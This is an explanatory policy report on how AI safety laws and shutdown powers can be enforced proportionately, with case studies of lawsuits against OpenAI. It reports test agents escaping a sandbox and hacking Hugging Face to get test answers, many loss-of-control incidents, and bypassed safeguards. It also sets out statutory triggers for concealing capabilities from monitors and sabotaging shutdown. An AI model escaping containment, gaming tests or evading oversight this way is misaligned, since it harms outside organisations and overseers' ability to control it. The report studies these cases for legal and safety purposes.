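# Proportionate enforcement against AI developers that break safety rules

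## Safety duties of AI developers and the two kinds of enforcement

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess serious risks, publish how they manage them and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Enforcement of such laws is proportionate when the state's response helps achieve its aim, is no harsher than necessary and is in balance with the harm it prevents. Responses range from mild ones, such as a letter asking for documents or a fine that a court sets after months of argument, to harsh ones, such as an order that takes a widely used model offline the same day, possibly before anyone has established that its developer did anything wrong.

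A safety duty is a legal obligation on an AI developer to assess, reduce, disclose or report serious risks from its models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Legislators have no agreed measure of capability, so they mostly define frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train their models, counted in arithmetic operations, and sometimes also by revenue.

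### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the company's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model presents a "systemic risk".

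The duties that matter most for this report fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, record and report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack.

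These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can enforce this part of the Act, could not use its powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, though few of those are still frontier models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. A developer above the threshold whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large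 frontier developer" and has additional duties.

The main duty of these large developers is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how it manages risks from using the model internally. SB 53 leaves each company to set its own limits on how dangerous a model may be, and makes it a violation to break them. The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

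All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report it. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of how they assess the risk from using their models internally, every three months by default.

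New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now much like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it replaced the entire 2025 text. The two laws have the same thresholds. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls their required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

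Enforcement differs more. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The reports go to a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That office can write further rules, and the large developers pay its costs. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence but includes no safety test, because the statement covers owners, addresses and contact persons. The stated sanction for not filing is a daily penalty, imposed after notice and a hearing. New York may also bring enforcement action against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*,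 although a spokesperson declined to explain how.

The New York State Senate's codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office, DIGIT, has opened its registration portal (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement in court (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

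The third law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modelled on the other two, but it also requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must also report incidents to those two offices within 72 hours, as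 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audit may prove the most useful of these duties for enforcement, because it gives the state evidence of a breach from a source other than the developer.

Most of the Illinois law applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, a developer that ignores its own framework risks enforcement in California and New York, but presumably not in Illinois.

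| Law | Who owes the main safety duties | Who enforces | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption at 10²⁵ operations) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; powers 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
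| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Attorney General; DIGIT for disclosure filings | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

The penalty clauses in the Californian and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents, but neither clause penalizes it for failing to do so. A heavily funded laboratory with little revenue would be in this position.

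### What each enforcer can do

The Commission has the fullest set of tools. In rising order of severity, following the account of the Future of Life Institute, they are:

1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission can ask for the documentation that the provider has to keep, and for anything else it needs.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). It can do this when the provider's information is too thin to settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. Independent experts may do the work, and the provider must give access.
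3. Require measures (Article 93). These can be steps to comply with the Act. They can also be steps to reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk".
4. Restrict or withdraw the model. Under the same article the Commission can have the provider limit the model's availability, take it off the market or recall it.
5. Fine the provider (Article 101), up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

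Although Article 93 of the Act uses the word "request", a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission also does not have to use its listed powers in order. It can fine a provider for breaking a duty without first evaluating the model.

Others can also start the process. A majority of the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. These routes may matter more than they seem to, because the Commission has said that for companies that sign its code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, it will focus on whether they follow the code.

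The American states have far fewer enforcement powers. Under SB 53, the only sanction for breaking a safety duty is a civil penalty, a sum payable to the state without a criminal conviction, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Act provides for injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. It gives no official the power to suspend a model. The penalty clause of the RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Latham & Watkins reports that in Illinois, too, enforcement is through civil penalties and only by the Attorney General.

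However, the Californian and New York statutes leave other laws in place, and attorneys general are already using those laws against AI companies. Some states have sued over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The states have generally relied on consumer protection law. The frontier statutes would often help little in such cases, even where they are in force. Under SB 53, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

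### Punishing a breach and averting a danger

All of this is ordinary enforcement, in which a regulator or court follows general procedure, with notice, evidence, a chance to answer, a reasoned decision and an appeal. An exceptional power lets the state restrict a developer at once, before that procedure is complete. It may rest on a statute written for emergencies or on national-security law, as with the US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline. In some fields, EU law also lets a regulator issue temporary orders, called interim measures, in urgent cases before it has decided whether anyone broke a rule.

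An exceptional power is typically used to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend, limit or withdraw a model or to halt its training. The order is exceptional because it restricts the developer before the full argument is heard. The same restrictions can also follow from ordinary enforcement, since the Commission can have a provider withdraw a model at the end of an ordinary proceeding, and a court can do much the same by injunction after a trial.

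Penalties and stop orders also have different grounds. To impose a penalty, the enforcer has to prove that the developer owed a duty and failed in it, and the amount then depends on how serious the failure was. The case for a stop order depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and whether restricting the model would prevent it. It doesn't depend on whether the developer is to blame, so an enforcer may issue a stop order against a company that broke no rule.

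Under the present statutes, a developer could easily meet its safety duties and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a large developer tests a model as its framework prescribes, publishes every document on time and releases the model. Two months later, outside researchers find a way around the safeguards that yields expert help with a pathogen. SB 53 penalizes missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the company's own framework, but not the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, so an attorney general might find nothing to sue over. Conversely, a company that knowingly overstates how well it follows its framework commits a violation even if its model could hurt nobody.

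A danger may grow while lawyers collect evidence, but a past breach will not. A fine settles the matter once the company has paid it, whereas a stop order is justified only while the danger lasts. That is the reason for a sunset, a date on which an order or power lapses unless someone renews it. A blameless developer that has to switch off a model also loses revenue to protect the public, and its customers lose a tool they depend on. Compensation is therefore a fair question for stop orders, though never for fines.

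Some instruments have features of both kinds of enforcement. An injunction governs future conduct, but a court normally grants one only against a party that has broken the law, probably has, or is about to. The Commission's power to require risk mitigation under Article 93 is based more on danger, because it depends on a substantiated concern about the model rather than a breach. The Commission can still use it only after an evaluation.

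### The proportionality test

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and it binds the Commission whenever it fines a company or restricts a product. German administrative courts developed the principle as a check on the police, and the EU's Court of Justice later adopted it. The test has three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning it can achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. And it must be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning its burden is not out of balance with its benefit, even if nothing milder would work.

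Suppose a developer reports an incident three days late, after it has already contained the problem. The state's aim is to get prompt reports in future. A modest penalty or an order to repair the company's reporting procedure would suit that aim. Withdrawing the model might also deter lateness, but it fails on necessity, because the milder measures would probably work as well. It would also fail on balance, since every user would lose the model over a three-day delay. If the late report instead revealed that the company's agents still had access to a hospital's computers, the reporting breach would be the same, but the aim would now be to end the intrusion. A fine for lateness would not help to do that, while an immediate restriction on the agents may pass all three steps.

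American law has no single test of this kind. Its nearest counterparts are separate rules, each covering part of the ground.

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government wanted to confiscate all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveller had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The Supreme Court refused, because forfeiting the whole sum would have been grossly disproportional to a failure to report. An AI developer's failure to file an incident report is a close parallel. The standard is lenient to the government, however, because it allows fines that are merely higher than necessary. The Court applied the same limit to state governments in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019).

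The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee due process, which governs how the state makes decisions. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's own interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. A company can usually expect a hearing before it loses something valuable, but courts have long allowed the hearing to come afterwards in an emergency.

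The third rule, which federal courts apply to injunctions, is that the order should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. This is close to the European step of necessity. A court following the rule would hesitate to shut down a whole model if disabling one feature would end the harm. But the rule governs court injunctions, so it does not bind an agency acting under national-security law.

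### Four positions

People who accept that frontier developers should have safety duties disagree about which kind of enforcement those duties need. Their views fall into four broad positions.

- Ordinary regulators and courts should do the work, with enough staff, information and legal authority to do it well.
- Legislatures should write a shutdown power into statute for the rare case that cannot wait, with defined triggers, time limits and review by a court.
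- The executive should act under the national-security law it already has, because a grave danger may arrive before any new statute does.
- Governments should have no power to shut down a model by emergency order, because mistakes and political abuse would do more harm than the power would prevent.

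## The case for ordinary regulators and courts

People who would leave enforcement to ordinary regulators and courts argue that these can deal with almost every breach of a safety duty, provided they start gently and become stricter when a developer resists. This theory comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist who had studied coal mines, drug makers and nursing homes. They advised regulators to begin with persuasion, move to a harsher measure when a company refuses to cooperate, and ease off once it does. They drew the measures as a pyramid in which most cases should end near the base, with persuasion at the bottom, warnings and penalties above it, and the loss of the company's licence at the top.

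A regulator has reason to start with a mild request, because it usually can't tell at first why a company broke a rule. Some companies misread the rule, some lack the skill to follow it, and some profit from breaking it. A heavy fine may turn a willing company hostile, while friendly advice is wasted on one that profits from the breach. The company's response to a mild request helps the regulator tell which kind it is dealing with. This matters a good deal in AI, where officials learn most of what they know about unreleased models from the developers.

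### Why mild steps need a severe one behind them

A company that weighs costs will agree to a request only if refusing would cost more than complying. Suppose a state asks a developer to repair its testing environment, which would cost $20 million in work and delay. If the harshest penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer saves $19 million by refusing, and milder steps fail too. Suppose instead that a court could also halt a training run, which would cost the developer $200 million, and the developer puts the chance of that at one in five. Refusing then has an expected cost of at least $40 million, so the developer does better to agree at the first request, and the state never has to go to court.

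The developer also has to believe that the state would use the sanction. Withdrawing all its models might cost the same company $5 billion, but it would also cut off every business and hospital that relies on them. The developer might reasonably put the chance of such an order over one badly built testing environment at one in a thousand. Its expected loss is then $5 million, a quarter of the cost of the repair. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly argued that companies had little reason to fear agencies whose only serious sanction was revoking a licence, because revocation was too drastic for most breaches. An agency needs a range of sanctions so that it always has a next step it would be willing to take.

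Courts can halt one experiment or require one safeguard and leave the rest of the business alone, which is a good argument for using them to enforce safety rules. California's SB 53 has a weakness here, because it backs its duties only with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Starting with persuasion and escalating gradually to harsher measures assumes that the danger can wait. That is true of a missing document, but it may not be true when an AI agent is loose in a hospital's network. Braithwaite later described starting with persuasion as a presumption that a regulator may override for compelling reasons, so the theory does not require a warning letter first in an emergency.

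### The steps for an AI developer

Applied to frontier developers, the pyramid has roughly seven steps above informal persuasion.

| Step | What happens | Breach it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information demand | The state requires documents and answers | A suspected breach, or an incident report too thin to judge |
| Agreed correction | The developer promises a repair by a set date | A late report or a gap in a framework, at a company that admits the fault |
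| Outside audit | An independent expert checks the developer's practices | Doubts about whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Compliance order | A regulator orders a specific repair | A known defect that the developer has left alone |
| Civil penalty | A court or regulator makes the developer pay | A concealed incident or a false statement about safety |
| Injunction | A court forbids a practice or requires a safeguard | A dangerous practice that continues or will probably recur |
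| Supervised settlement | The developer accepts detailed terms, and a monitor reports on them to the court | Repeated failures that will take months or years to repair |

California tried persuasion first. In September 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about harm to children who use ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

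States can demand information together. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Iowa and 15 other states then demanded records on unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures. This was a mild step, but it had some force because the states warned Altman of sanctions if the company failed to preserve documents, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

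An agreed correction is quick and inexpensive, but someone has to check that the company keeps its promise. Bonta made such an agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The binding agreement required the company to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A coalition later asked Bonta to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments well enough to provide independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets, according to an Economic Security Project press release. The attack on Hugging Face happened while the agreement was in force, so the committee either missed the weakness in OpenAI's testing or failed to get it fixed.

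American states lack the compliance order that the European Commission has, so an attorney general has to persuade a judge to order a repair.

Attorneys general already reach settlements that courts can enforce, and supervised settlements would build on that practice. California's settlement with Aspen Dental, which provides business services to dental practices, combines $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution with court-ordered terms on its conduct, according to the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection*. Breaking court-approved terms like these can be contempt of court. A settlement with an AI developer would probably also need a technical monitor, since a judge can tell whether an advertisement is misleading but not whether a testing environment is secure.

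### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. SB 53 is similar but doesn't require state approval, so a developer can comply by writing weak rules and following them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026, would address this with two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, that every large developer would have to commission. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so the requirement would also cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells little.

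The second audit applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. This auditor judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The audit also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

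The auditor gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings before the government sees them. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the auditor has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the auditor's opinion. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the auditor must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

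Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that kept its auditor out for a month could owe $30 million. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in to the scheme can also seek an injunction. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

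The scheme has two weak points. First, the developer chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors a commercial reason to be lenient. To counter this, the Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Revocation is the main check on auditors, because the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Second, the audit provisions penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, give access or answer a report, but do not clearly require it to make the repairs the auditor recommends. The bill leaves later regulations to define when corrective action is mandatory. Without a firm rule, a developer could answer every report on time and change very little.

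### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models without some of the safeguards in its public products, relying instead on a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the sandbox. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's filing as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

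Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the lawsuit is a clear example of escalation after a refusal. Suing also lets the state use the court's procedures to compel documents.

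The inquiry had already led OpenAI to acknowledge more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California brings two claims against OpenAI. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. It also argues that OpenAI let agents into other organizations' systems without authorization. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Polluted rivers and blocked roads are the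 classic cases. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet, and that this harm outweighs the social value of the tests.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer. Even then, the orders are likely to matter more than the money.

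The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute for its two claims, and press reports on the filing do not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies would also fit SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. But the general laws, unlike SB 53, let the state seek an injunction. That is a plausible reason for choosing them, and it supports the view that regulators should use general law alongside specialized statutes.

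OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint about unequal treatment deserves consideration, because a rule that binds one company may simply help its rivals. However, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. OpenAI's defence of its own conduct is harder to assess while the two sides disagree about how much it handed over. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

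### Florida's motion to stop new models

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. He is suing on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

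On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. He also wants the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without notice, and presenting the product as safe or as having human attributes. The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's warnings about AI. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Florida's lawyers wrote, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

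OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its sandbox and reached a public chatbot. The motion would make that voluntary pause a legal duty while the case runs, and an outsider instead of OpenAI would decide when the pause ended.

The court probably lacks the power to ban development. Florida relies on a consumer-protection provision under which an injunction is "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* concludes that the order would not seem to have force beyond Florida's borders. OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge could restrict how it offers ChatGPT to Floridians but probably could not stop a training run in another state. Florida won an early ruling when the federal judge Aileen Cannon sent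 the case back to state court after OpenAI had tried to move it. Mid-November coverage of the state lawsuits mentions no decision on the motion for an injunction.

The request also fits poorly with the rule that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than necessary. Warnings and age limits would address deception and harm to young users. A ban on all new models, including harmless ones, goes well beyond that, and the judge can refuse it while granting the narrower orders. An official with the power to issue stop orders would not first have to satisfy a judge that the ban was no broader than necessary.

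If executives' public warnings become evidence for an injunction, other developers may say less about their risks. Persuasion works only if companies volunteer information, so attorneys general would do better to rely on internal documents and broken promises.

Other ordinary proceedings are under way. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

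### Whether old doctrines give developers fair notice

Critics object that an engineer can't tell from words such as "unfair" and "nuisance" how secure a sandbox has to be. A developer may follow the best practice it knows and years later learn from a court that this was not enough.

The objection is weak against claims of deception. A company knows what it has told the public and is best placed to know whether it is true. If California proves that OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, OpenAI can hardly argue that it had no warning.

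Unfairness is a harder case, and American courts have already dealt with it in cybersecurity. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had stolen customers' payment data from a hotel chain, which argued that it could not tell from the word "unfair" what security it needed. A federal appeals court held that the company had fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not identify specific acts that the company had to stop or perform. Under these two rulings, enforcers can bring a case under a broad standard, but any resulting order must be specific.

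Nuisance is the least predictable of California's legal theories, because courts disagree about how far it extends beyond land and physical obstruction. A California appeals court accepted it in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 against an opioid maker. A developer could not confidently predict how a judge would apply it to software testing.

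Enforcing a vague standard is fairer when the state escalates in steps. A developer that has received a subpoena, a request for a specific repair and an auditor's report knows what the state objects to before it faces a penalty. Enforcement is least fair when a state goes straight to large penalties for past conduct. States can avoid this by first seeking a precise order and reserving heavy penalties for deception and breaches of that order.

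### State courts and national policy

Another objection is that a judge in San Francisco or Highlands County, Florida, might end up setting AI policy for the whole country. Developers train one model for all their customers, so they can't easily follow one set of testing rules in California and another in Texas. Most state attorneys general are elected and may gain from suing a famous company. OpenAI has asked for rules that cover the entire industry, "not just one company".

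The limit on Florida's injunction partly answers this objection. But OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so an order there on how the company tests its models would in practice protect and burden people everywhere. State lawsuits have had such effects before. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest cigarette makers on terms that restricted tobacco advertising across most of the country, without an act of Congress.

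Supporters of ordinary enforcement can accept this and still defend the lawsuits. A court decides on the evidence against one company, must give reasons and can be reversed on appeal. Congress can also replace the result with a national rule. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of fellow attorneys general themselves urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice.

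The FRONTIER Act would coordinate enforcement without excluding the states. State attorneys general could sue under it, but if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the court would suspend the state's case on those points. The state's case could resume if the federal case were dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. This would prevent duplicate suits over the bill's duties and let a state sue first if federal officials had not acted.

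## The case for a shutdown power written into statute

Lawsuits, audits and settlements take months or years, and an AI system could do irreparable harm in less time. Supporters of a statutory shutdown power want the legislature to decide in advance when the state may stop a model immediately, who may give the order and how the developer can contest it.

Supporters of a statutory shutdown power start from the limits of fines and damages. A court can make a company pay for stolen data or lost business, but no payment can bring back people killed by an engineered pathogen. A developer also couldn't pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest harms. By contrast, a mistaken suspension mostly costs money, which the state could repay, unless hospitals or other essential services depend on the model.

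How sure officials need to be before suspending a model depends on how the cost of the suspension compares with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that a week's suspension would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and that a feared attack would cause $20 billion in damage. The suspension is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than one percentage point. A civil court normally asks whether the state's claims are more likely true than not, and a government that waited for that much proof would miss many worthwhile suspensions. But if the attackers could switch to another company's model, the suspension might achieve almost nothing, however likely the attack was.

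Supporters also argue that a government without a suitable power will stretch laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Under a statute designed for the purpose, officials might have told Anthropic to block the risky cybersecurity uses and leave the rest of the model running.

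### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services.

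The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Until CISA changed the revenue test, the bill would have a gap like SB 53's for heavily funded laboratories with little revenue.

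CISA would also have 90 days to write rules on the shutdown ability. Each company would have to be able to stop running a model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would have to consider a graduated scheme for cases where evidence points to a credible risk, with steps ranging from slowing the model or reducing its computing power, through disabling one capability, to suspension and full shutdown. A company might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter a good deal to a hospital or a power company. Developers that publish their models' weights would have trouble complying because they cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

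The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
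- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

Before deciding, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The measures would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to carry them out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify operators and users where it could. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. CISA would check compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report the decision to Congress.

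A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill would not change that.

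The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts and does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. A time limit, such as two weeks, renewable on fresh evidence, would suit this power because urgency is its only justification.

### Which dangers the bill would reach

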